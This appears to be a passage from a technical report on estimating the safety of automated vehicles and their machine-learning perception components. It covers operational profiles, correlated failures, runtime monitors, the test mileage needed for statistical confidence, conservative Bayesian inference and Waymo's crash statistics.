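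The result also depends on how finely the developers divide situations into types. If the shuttle's developers put everyone on foot into one type, for example, a person pushing a bicycle will never count as new. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, analysed recordings of people's movements from wearable sensors. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement gave 78, and increased the share of situations with too few examples. With a still finer division, situations with fewer than five examples each made up about 95% of expected use. Broad types therefore give only a lower bound on what is missing.

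A new type of situation may be harmless, so Li and colleagues count only new types of failure. They also calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal one, and this limit stays valid no matter how often testers check it or when they stop. On records of AI coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that this chance was below 1 in 10. Safety targets for vehicles are far stricter. With 10,000 encounters, the smallest Good-Turing estimate above zero is 1 in 10,000.

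Another approach assumes how common a missing type of situation is. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a method that models the search as repeated draws from an urn and calculates how many draws are needed to be reasonably sure of having seen every type. For a single type that makes up 1 in 10,000 situations, it takes about 30,000 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. However, the actual frequency of an unseen type is unknown.

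Rare hazards can also add up. If 1,000 triggering conditions each occurred once in 10 million miles, a vehicle would meet one every 10,000 miles on average, yet fixing any one condition would remove only a thousandth of these encounters. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of these conditions may then cost more than developers can afford, which makes it hard to decide when to stop searching.

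### Capping consequences

Warg and colleagues propose to avoid listing situations when setting safety goals. Their quantitative risk norm divides harm into classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each class. Developers then divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out. One type might be a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h. Near misses count too, for example when the vehicle passes within a metre of someone at more than 10 km/h. For every class of harm, the contributions from all incident types must stay within the limit:

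contribution of type 1 + contribution of type 2 + … ≤ maximum frequency for the class

Suppose the shuttle's developers allow 10 low-speed collisions with people per million hours, of which 70% would cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. That gives 7 light and 3 moderate injuries. If faster collisions added 2 moderate injuries, the total would be 5, and if the norm allowed only 4, the developers would have to lower one of the collision limits. Warg and colleagues add that meeting the totals is not enough. It would hardly be acceptable for all the permitted deaths to be those of children, even if children were harder for the vehicle to avoid.

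A list of outcomes has the advantage that it can be complete, unlike a list of situations, because a vehicle either hits a pedestrian or does not, whatever led up to it. Some incidents are still hard to define, such as a crash that the automated vehicle causes between two other cars without touching either.

However, the norm does not show what could cause the incidents. Uber could have set a strict limit on collisions with pedestrians without discovering that its software discarded an object's earlier positions. Warg and colleagues accept that engineers will still need to analyse scenarios and failures when they design the vehicle to meet the limits. The developers also have to show that the vehicle will meet the limits, which requires estimating how often its detector and other parts will err.

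### Weighting scenarios by frequency

Analysing hazards scenario by scenario, as McDermid and colleagues prefer, gives engineers something specific to test. But many catalogues describe scenarios with a fixed set of tags, and *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* points out that this cannot reveal scenarios the tags do not cover. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness for a similar reason. A catalogue can score well on coverage while its scenarios omit relevant details of the driving data. For example, it might include people crossing at every kind of junction without recording whether they were pushing anything.

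Analysts can also weight each scenario by how often it occurs. Op den Camp and de Gelder estimate the total risk by multiplying three quantities for each scenario and adding up the results:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (frequency of the scenario × probability of a crash in it × severity of the crash)

Developers can take the frequencies from cars already on the road, and the crash probabilities and severities from simulation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a similar split between how often a triggering condition occurs and how likely the vehicle is to behave dangerously when it does. The shuttle's fault tree already has this form. Splitting the estimate lets developers measure each part in the most suitable way and test the vehicle's response to rare situations without waiting for them to occur on the road. But they must show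 that results from different sources can be validly combined.

Risk estimates can be wrong if they treat conditions that tend to occur together as independent. Low sun may be uncommon over a whole year but common at the hour when children walk to school. Multiplying the yearly frequency of low sun by the yearly frequency of children crossing would then underestimate how often the two coincide. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* therefore includes the dependence between scenarios and their triggering conditions among the information developers need.

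The measured frequency of a hazard also depends on how the recording vehicles were driven. Human drivers may slow down near a school before any child steps out, so their cars record few emergencies there. A shuttle that does not slow down will have more emergencies, and its developers will underestimate its risk if they use the human drivers' figures.

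## Estimating how often a learned component fails

The shuttle's fault tree assumes that the detector misses 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians for whom the shuttle has to brake. Unlike the backup brake, a newly trained detector has no service history from which to estimate this rate. The developers could instead test the detector on pictures in which people have already labelled the pedestrians, and count the misses. Ten misses in 100,000 pictures would give an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

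The fraction of misses on the test pictures equals the probability of failure in use only if the shuttle will meet the same kinds of pedestrians in the same proportions, and if a miss in a picture matters as much as a miss on the road.

### Weighting errors by use and by harm

The operational profile is the set of frequencies with which different inputs and situations occur in actual use. Suppose that 90,000 of the test pictures show pedestrians in even light, of whom the detector misses 2, and 10,000 show pedestrians in low sun, of whom it misses 8. If 4 in 10 of the pedestrians on the shuttle's winter route appear in low sun, the miss rate in use is:

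0.6 × 2/90,000 + 0.4 × 8/10,000 = 1/3,000

The detector is the same, and so are the test results, but the failure rate is more than three times higher.

A learned component can fail much more often on some types of input than on others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two. The evaluators chose the mixes for illustration. Real mixes are hard to measure because usage records are often sparse for important kinds of task.

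*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems made of several language models, therefore treats the profile itself as uncertain. Its statistical model in effect adds a few imaginary observations to the log of actual use and allows for every way of dividing them among the types. If the shuttle's log recorded only 10 pedestrians, one of them in low sun, adding two imaginary observations would put the share in low sun anywhere from 1/12 to 3/12. With the test results above, the miss rate would then lie between about 1 in 11,500 and 1 in 4,600. A log of 10,000 pedestrians would make this range very narrow, but the range would apply only if future use resembled the log.

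Many errors would also do no harm. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on two public collections of driving recordings and rated each error by its likely effect on the car. For a missed vehicle, they calculated the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors. One detector, which combined cameras with lidar (laser ranging), missed 3,865 cars in one collection, and 919 of those misses would have required braking at 4 m/s² or more. That count is too high because the calculation ignored lanes, and roughly nine in ten of the critical missed cars in that collection were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth studying, not to certify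 a vehicle.

A plain miss rate may therefore overstate the danger, but it may also understate it. The shuttle's fault tree needs the miss rate among pedestrians for whom the shuttle has to brake, who may be harder to see than most, for example because they step out from behind a van. The developers should take their weights from encounters that require braking, not from everyone the cameras record.

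If logs do not separate misses from false alarms, assessors can also ask for too little evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who distinguishes the two kinds of error, and assumes the worst that the evidence allows, would need about 10 trillion further decisions without an error to regain 95% confidence in the claimed rate. An assessor who does not distinguish them would ask for about a thousandth as many and believe this was cautious.

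### A cell-by-cell estimate

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turned this weighting into a full method for classifiers, which are programs that assign each input a label. They estimate the probability that a classifier will mislabel the next random input, by dividing all possible inputs into small cells:

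λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the overall failure probability, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the proportion of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The low-sun calculation is the same sum with two large cells.

A demonstration of the method uses a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier must label points in a square. If the labels stand for red and green traffic lights, calling a red light green is dangerous, while calling a green light red only causes delay. The demonstration counts both kinds of error.

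Dong and colleagues divided a square with sides of length 1 into cells. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they made each cell 0.004 wide. This gave 250 × 250 cells, and all the points within a cell should have the same correct label. They then estimated how often inputs fall in each cell by replacing every recorded point with a small smooth hump and adding the humps together. Cells near many recorded points get a high frequency, and a cell with no recorded points can still get a low, nonzero frequency.

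They then drew random points in each cell, ran the classifier on them and counted the errors. They took the label of the cell's recorded points as the correct answer or, if the cell was empty, the classifier's own majority answer. If a cell contained recorded points with conflicting labels, they counted the classifier as wrong throughout the cell. Finally, they multiplied each cell's error rate by its frequency and added up the results. They did the same for two more artificial datasets.

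| Dataset | Error on test data | Average error with all cells equal | Average error with cells weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens challenge, weighting raised the estimate by almost two-thirds. The classifier's errors were concentrated near the middle of the square, where the two labels meet and inputs were most frequent.

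The weighted estimates are well below the test errors, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But the method assumes that the data represent actual use. If they do, the test error is an estimate of the failure rate in use, and the two figures should be close. The empty cells may explain part of the gap. If a classifier gives the same wrong answer everywhere in an empty cell, the method records no errors there.

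Images need a different procedure, because a grid over every pixel would have far too many cells. Dong and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimated frequencies from those. They then picked a random sample of images and tested slightly altered copies of each, using two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. With ordinary training, the average error on altered copies was higher than the test error (2.35% for digits and 8.54% for photographs). Weighting by use lowered the estimate a lot for digits, where some kinds of image were much more common than others, and changed it less for photographs.

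Dong and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images altered to mislead it. This lowered the estimated failure rate for both collections, although the test error for photographs nearly doubled to 16.28%. It also lowered the estimated failure rate of a simulated underwater vehicle's detector, which had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and the vehicle's docking cage. On a real wheeled robot that read five traffic signs, however, adversarial training reduced average precision (a score that reflects both missed and false detections) from 0.99 to 0.80. They took the robot's results as a warning that such training can make a detector less reliable overall.

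The method can help developers choose between two versions of a detector, a choice for which neither test accuracy nor robustness is enough alone. It has to meet a higher standard for the shuttle's fault tree, because the absolute failure rate must be accurate.

The estimate depends on seven stated assumptions, several of which Dong and colleagues expect to fail in practice. Developers often balance training data across categories so that the model learns the rare ones, so the data do not reflect how often each category occurs in use. The majority answer in an empty cell is unreliable wherever the classifier does worse than chance. The method treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, though lighting and other natural conditions follow patterns. It also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, an assumption that Dong and colleagues call hard to justify but keep because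 it simplifies the mathematics. For images, they count only the uncertainty from sampling and ignore errors in the estimated frequencies and in the local tests.

The method also covers only classification. A detector must locate a pedestrian in time and keep track of them, but Dong and colleagues leave those functions to later work.

### When protections fail together

Even a correct miss rate can give the wrong collision rate. The shuttle's original figure assumed that the backup brake fails 1 time in 100, whether or not the detector has just missed someone. Suppose instead that it fails in 1 in 10 of the cases the detector misses:

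10⁻³ braking situations per mile × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁸ collisions per mile

The rate is ten times the original 10⁻⁹. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would average one collision a year instead of one every ten years. A measure that prevents such collisions would therefore be worth ten times as much.

Separate tests of the two parts might never reveal this. Suppose that 1 in 100 braking situations happens in heavy rain, which blurs the camera's view and makes the road slippery. The detector misses 1 in 100 pedestrians in the rain and none in dry weather, while the backup fails to stop the shuttle 1 time in 10 in the rain and 1 time in 110 otherwise. Averaged over all weather, the detector still misses 1 in 10,000 and the backup still fails 1 time in 100. But every miss happens in the rain, where the backup fails 1 time in 10. Although neither failure causes the other, rain is a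 common cause of both, so multiplying the two averages underestimates how often they happen together by a factor of 10.

Programs written by separate teams for the same task can still fail on the same inputs, though engineers once hoped that separate development would prevent this. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

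Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI systems had written in three programming languages. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on 115 of the million inputs, but they did so on 429. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Redundancy still helped, as single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131.

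In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) showed that object detectors share errors too. They used images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false alarms.

| Arrangement | Objects that every detector or camera got wrong |
|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% |
| Same detector, two cameras | 15.5% |
| Same detector, five cameras | 9.7% |
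| Two different detectors, one camera | 9.6% |
| Five different detectors, one camera | 4.4% |

Their figures imply that, with independent errors, the two different detectors would both have been wrong on at most about 3.4% of objects. The actual figure was nearly three times that. Adding a second detector of a different design helped about as much as adding four cameras. Pairs from the same family did worse, with both detectors wrong on about 15% of objects. No voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes. The scenes were simulated and the error rates were high, so these ratios may not apply to a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000.

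Li, Sarna and Lin also found an effect of design in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). They trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 photographs and compared the models' errors on 500 others. The errors of two convolutional networks, a type commonly used for image recognition, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. The test was small, and the researchers had not tried to make the models accurate. Better models may not fail more independently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models made more similar mistakes, though the same may not be true of pedestrian detectors.

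Using different kinds of sensor avoids some shared causes of failure. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while radar still measures distances correctly. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software for combining sensor data is often designed as if sensors degrade independently, which they do not when a fault arises in something they share. Delayed or frozen data, or an error in the sensors' recorded positions, can corrupt the combined picture while each sensor appears healthy. To use a figure such as 1 in 10 with confidence, the shuttle's developers would have to measure how often the backup fails when the detector misses someone. At 1 miss in 10,000, such situations are rare in any test.

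### Errors that last for several seconds

A camera records the same pedestrian many times a second, so a detector that misses them in one frame can still detect them in the next. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software stores earlier detections and loses the vehicle only after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 1 frame in 10 and each miss were independent, the chance of missing every frame in a given run of 14 would be 10⁻¹⁴.

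Real misses can last much longer than that. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues examined, a detector missed a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. In another, it missed a vehicle in the car's lane for about 19 seconds (38 frames at two frames per second). Whatever makes an object hard to recognise in one frame, such as an odd shape or poor light, is usually still present in the next.

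*GateTrace* (2026) shows how much the timing of misses matters, even when the miss rate per frame is the same. It uses software that counts people crossing a line in crowd videos. With half of the observations deleted at scattered moments, the software still found about 90% of the crossings. With the same number deleted in unbroken stretches, it found about 22%.

The shuttle's developers should therefore count misses per encounter. Ten thousand frames of one man waiting at a bus stop are closer to a single observation than to 10,000. Encounters can also resemble one another, for example when they all happen on the same sunny afternoon.

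Salako and Muhammad calculated how doubt about independence affects confidence in a claim that a classifier fails less than 1 time in 100. At first, each further decision without a failure raised the assessor's worst-case confidence in the claim. Later failure-free decisions lowered that confidence, eventually to zero, however small the initial doubt. A very long run of successes could mean that the classifier is reliable or that easy conditions have persisted. More testing of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations, which also affects how much evidence assessors need for a whole vehicle.

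### New conditions and new versions

Distribution shift can change the weights or the error rates in the sum that Dong and colleagues use. If low sun becomes more common but looks the same as before, only the weights change, and the developers can recalculate the miss rate without new tests. If snow changes how everyone looks, the error rates are out of date as well. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the frequencies while the system is running and using software to detect sudden changes in them. This doesn't require people to label new images, but updating the error rates requires correct labels.

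After retraining, the existing error rates all describe the old version. The weights may remain valid because the streets and pedestrians stay the same, but they can change if the new version makes the shuttle drive differently. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods for reusing evidence from an earlier version, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. The developers of a retrained detector would have to support that assumption with evidence, since the detector's average accuracy can rise while it gets worse at recognising people in low sun.

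Published error ranges cover little of this uncertainty. In the Siemens challenge, Dong and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 0.4891%, with a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 0.4899%. The test error was 1.80%, far above that bound. The bound accounts for the uncertainty from limited sampling if the assumptions hold, but not for the chance that they are wrong.

A runtime monitor can warn that an estimate may no longer apply. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied an aircraft that taxis without a pilot, using a neural network to estimate from camera images how far it is from the runway centreline. They built a second model that continually calculates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. This model combines the network's estimates with the aircraft's earlier positions, and includes a detector for unfamiliar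 images. When the detector raises an alarm, the model gives the image less weight. If the observations differ from those used to build the model, it spreads its probability evenly over the possible positions, which lowers its confidence and allows the aircraft to react.

That improves on a fixed figure from before deployment. However, Asaadi and colleagues worked in a flight simulator and built the second model with data from the same simulated environments as the network's training and test data. A monitor can also overlook an unfamiliar scene. If the shuttle slows down whenever its monitor raises an alarm, the monitor becomes another protection in the fault tree, with its own failure rate and common-cause failures. For example, if a pedestrian's clothing blends into a wall, the detector might miss the pedestrian and the monitor might raise no alarm because the image resembles an ordinary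 scene.

A monitor also cannot make an old estimate valid for a retrained network. Asaadi and colleagues note that learning during operation can invalidate an already accepted safety case, and suggest updating its written arguments between missions.

### Situations without precedent

Engineers have used likelihood and consequence for more than forty years to decide where to spend limited resources on safety. In *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment*, Johnson (2018) raises the more basic objection that both become hard to reason about when a control system has to respond to new situations on the basis of past training data. He aims to keep the foundations of risk assessment despite this difficulty.

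The cell-based method shows which situations the objection applies to. Where a cell contains labelled examples, developers can test the classifier repeatedly and count its errors, so a likelihood has a clear meaning even though the classifier learned from data. An empty cell has no recorded frequency and no correct label, so the method estimates the frequency by smoothing and uses the classifier's own answers as labels, even though the correctness of those answers is in question.

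How much this matters depends on how often new situations occur. In the earlier example of 10,000 recorded encounters, the developers estimated that 0.3% of future encounters would be of a new type. If the detector misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in familiar encounters and a fraction *u* in new ones, its overall miss rate is:

0.997 × 1/10,000 + 0.003 × *u*

If the detector misses 1 in 10 people in new types of encounter (*u* = 0.1), its overall miss rate is about 4 in 10,000. If it misses everyone in those encounters, the overall rate is about 31 in 10,000. Further tests on familiar types cannot narrow this range. The developers can reduce the share of encounters that are new types, currently 0.3%, by collecting more varied data or restricting the operating domain. They can also reduce the harm by making the shuttle stop when its monitor does not recognise a scene.

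Likelihood therefore remains usable for situations that recur, but Johnson's objection holds for the rest. An analyst can still assign a value to *u* as a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick would allow, but no test result supports one value over another. Two analysts who chose 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 would get overall miss rates that differ by a factor of nearly four.

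## What testing and driving records can show

The shuttle's developers could drive the finished vehicle and count collisions instead of estimating how often each part fails. The count would reflect failures with a shared cause, such as rain, and errors that last for several seconds. It would also include collisions caused by hazards that nobody had listed, as long as the shuttle met those hazards about as often in testing as in use. But serious collisions are so rare that measuring their frequency takes an enormous amount of driving.

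### How much driving a target requires

Suppose that each mile carries the same small probability *p* of a collision, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*). To claim with confidence *c* that the rate is below *p*, the developers must drive so far that a vehicle with rate *p* would have only a 1 − *c* chance of avoiding a collision:

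e^(−*pn*) = 1 − *c*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *c*) / *p*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the developers need about 3/*p* miles without a collision.

The shuttle's fault tree gave 10⁻⁹ collisions per mile when the detector and the backup brake failed independently, and 10⁻⁸ when they tended to fail together. Supporting 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million collision-free miles, and supporting 10⁻⁹ would take 3 billion. A hundred shuttles driving day and night at 20 mph would need about 17 years to cover 300 million miles and 171 years to cover 3 billion.

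Confidence of 95% means that a shuttle with a rate of *p* or worse would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean a 95% probability that the shuttle meets the target. A shuttle that meets the target can also fail the test. If the target is 10⁻⁸ collisions per mile and the shuttle's true rate is half that, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without a collision.

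The developers could plan a longer test that allows one collision. They would then need the probability of having no collision or one to be 5%:

e^(−*pn*) × (1 + *pn*) = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 4.74 / *p*

For a target of 10⁻⁸, allowing one collision raises the required distance from 300 million miles to 474 million. The larger figure applies only if the developers decided beforehand to allow the collision and to leave the shuttle unchanged after it.

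### The classic impossibility arguments

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to occur.

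Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could shorten the test by correcting each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experimental program whose failure probability had fallen to about 0.0008 per input after six corrections. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

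Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why such testing brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also noted that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to be confident that it has not is to run the software for a long time without a failure.

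They thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers treat other risks quantitatively. But they argued that nobody could demonstrate that complex software met the strictest targets.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the failure-free formula to cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars were at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would support a similar claim about injuries.

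Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven about 200 times as far without a human driver, but it reached that mileage only after its cars entered service, and mostly while carrying passengers.

These calculations assume that neither the driving conditions nor the vehicle will change. Strigini points out in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that both change in practice. The formula can therefore require too little driving. It also ignores everything that assessors knew before the test, which can make it require too much.

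### Using evidence from before the test

Bayesian inference lets assessors combine a prior belief about the failure rate with test results. They normally have to state that belief as a full probability distribution, which gives a probability to every possible range of rates. Few assessors can justify that much detail, so they often choose a distribution that is mathematically convenient. When the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion may depend heavily on that choice.

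Strigini and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. Assessors state only a limited belief they can defend. The method then finds whichever prior distribution consistent with that belief leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to Kalra and Paddock's question. They supposed that before any road testing, assessors were 90% confident that a car was at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability on a death rate just above that of human drivers, because testing takes longest to expose a car that is only slightly too dangerous.

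The initial odds are therefore 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Driving without a death has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1:

*n* = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If the assessors had been only 10% confident at the start, they would need 476 million miles. The reduction therefore comes entirely from the evidence behind the 90% confidence. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the original belief, however far the car drives without a death.

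Under this method, a single death can greatly increase the mileage required. Starting from the same 90% belief, showing that the rate is below 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes about 186 million miles if no one dies, but 3.88 billion if one death occurs. Under the conventional formula, the requirement rises only from about 730 million to 1.15 billion. The difference arises because the 90% belief covers every rate from the car's goal down to almost zero. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that a car meeting its goal would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence for the remaining 10% possibility, that the car misses its goal.

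Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on simulation, on verification of simple backup systems that do not use machine learning, and on how often similar systems turned out to be free of safety faults. The last kind of evidence is likely to be scarce for new learned components. Even modest doubt matters, as Strigini (2025) shows with a system whose calculated failure probability is 10⁻⁷ per mission. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and that the true figure is 10⁻²:

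0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The assessor should then expect about one failure in 1,000 missions. Almost all of that risk comes from the doubt, which safe operation under close monitoring gradually reduces.

### Starting with a few vehicles

A regulator deciding whether to allow a trial may need to know only whether an accident is likely during that trial. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) therefore calculates the probability of getting through a limited period without an accident. In the simplest version of the calculation, assessors state how confident they are that the system has no design fault that could ever cause an accident.

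If that confidence is 92%, any amount of mishap-free operation supports 95% confidence that five times as much further operation will also be mishap-free. For a fleet of fixed size, two months of safe operation supports that confidence for another ten months. A growing fleet reaches the same amount of operation sooner. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, a year of safe operation supports only about another year and a half.

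Operators can control the risk by expanding in stages. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten every month. The period for which it can be 95% confident of no mishap immediately drops to 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the period never drops below 15.4 months.

This works best for machines that do limited tasks in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that mishaps are impossible. They use the simple version only as an approximation for early trials. In their example, the assessors are 80% confident that the accident rate is below 10⁻⁸ per kilometre and want a 90% chance of no accident. One month of driving one test car then supports driving three the next month.

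Assessors still need to have most of their confidence in a system's long-term safety before the trial begins. To be 95% confident that it will have no mishap in a hundred times as much operation as they observed in the trial, they must have been almost 95% confident beforehand that it had no dangerous fault.

### Waymo's driving record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety data website, Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

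| Worst outcome of crash | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Expected with human drivers (approx.) | Reduction | 95% interval (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, not uncertainty in the human rates.

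The figures for human drivers come from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes and estimates of miles driven, both excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

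Waymo does not apply such a correction to serious crashes. It marks a crash as unknown in that category if it cannot obtain the police report in time, so the count of three serious crashes could rise. Even nine would be 84% fewer than expected.

The size of the reduction depends on the comparison. Waymo's injury-crash rate varied from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate varied from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reduction was 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers and older cars. An insurance study that Waymo cites used a stricter comparison, with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars.

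The reduction varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would lead to about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below the human rate. With one death, it would need about 435 million. The national rate also covers freeways and rural roads, so it is only a rough guide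 to city streets.

Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would also prevent deaths, but the simulations cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers cause, and an automated car might cause other kinds.

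*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a check of Waymo's crash record by an outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS researchers examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

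The injury result is very close to Waymo's own, although the researchers used a different method and a shorter period. Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage, so the result is not completely independent. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied more. In San Francisco, the rate was 35% lower than for human drivers, while in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, it was 4% higher. IIHS considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, partly because companies do not have to disclose how far their cars drive.

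Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on streets in the same cities. Whether a better average is enough for acceptance is a separate question. Waymo does not use this record to decide whether new software is ready for release.

### New software, new cities and freeways

Waymo's analysis combines data from all the software versions it has used. If a new version performed as well as the average so far, it would have about 7 injury crashes in its first 10 million miles. A large increase in injury crashes would soon be visible, but a change in the death rate could go undetected for hundreds of millions of miles.

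Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of a driving record carries over to a new version or a new city. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

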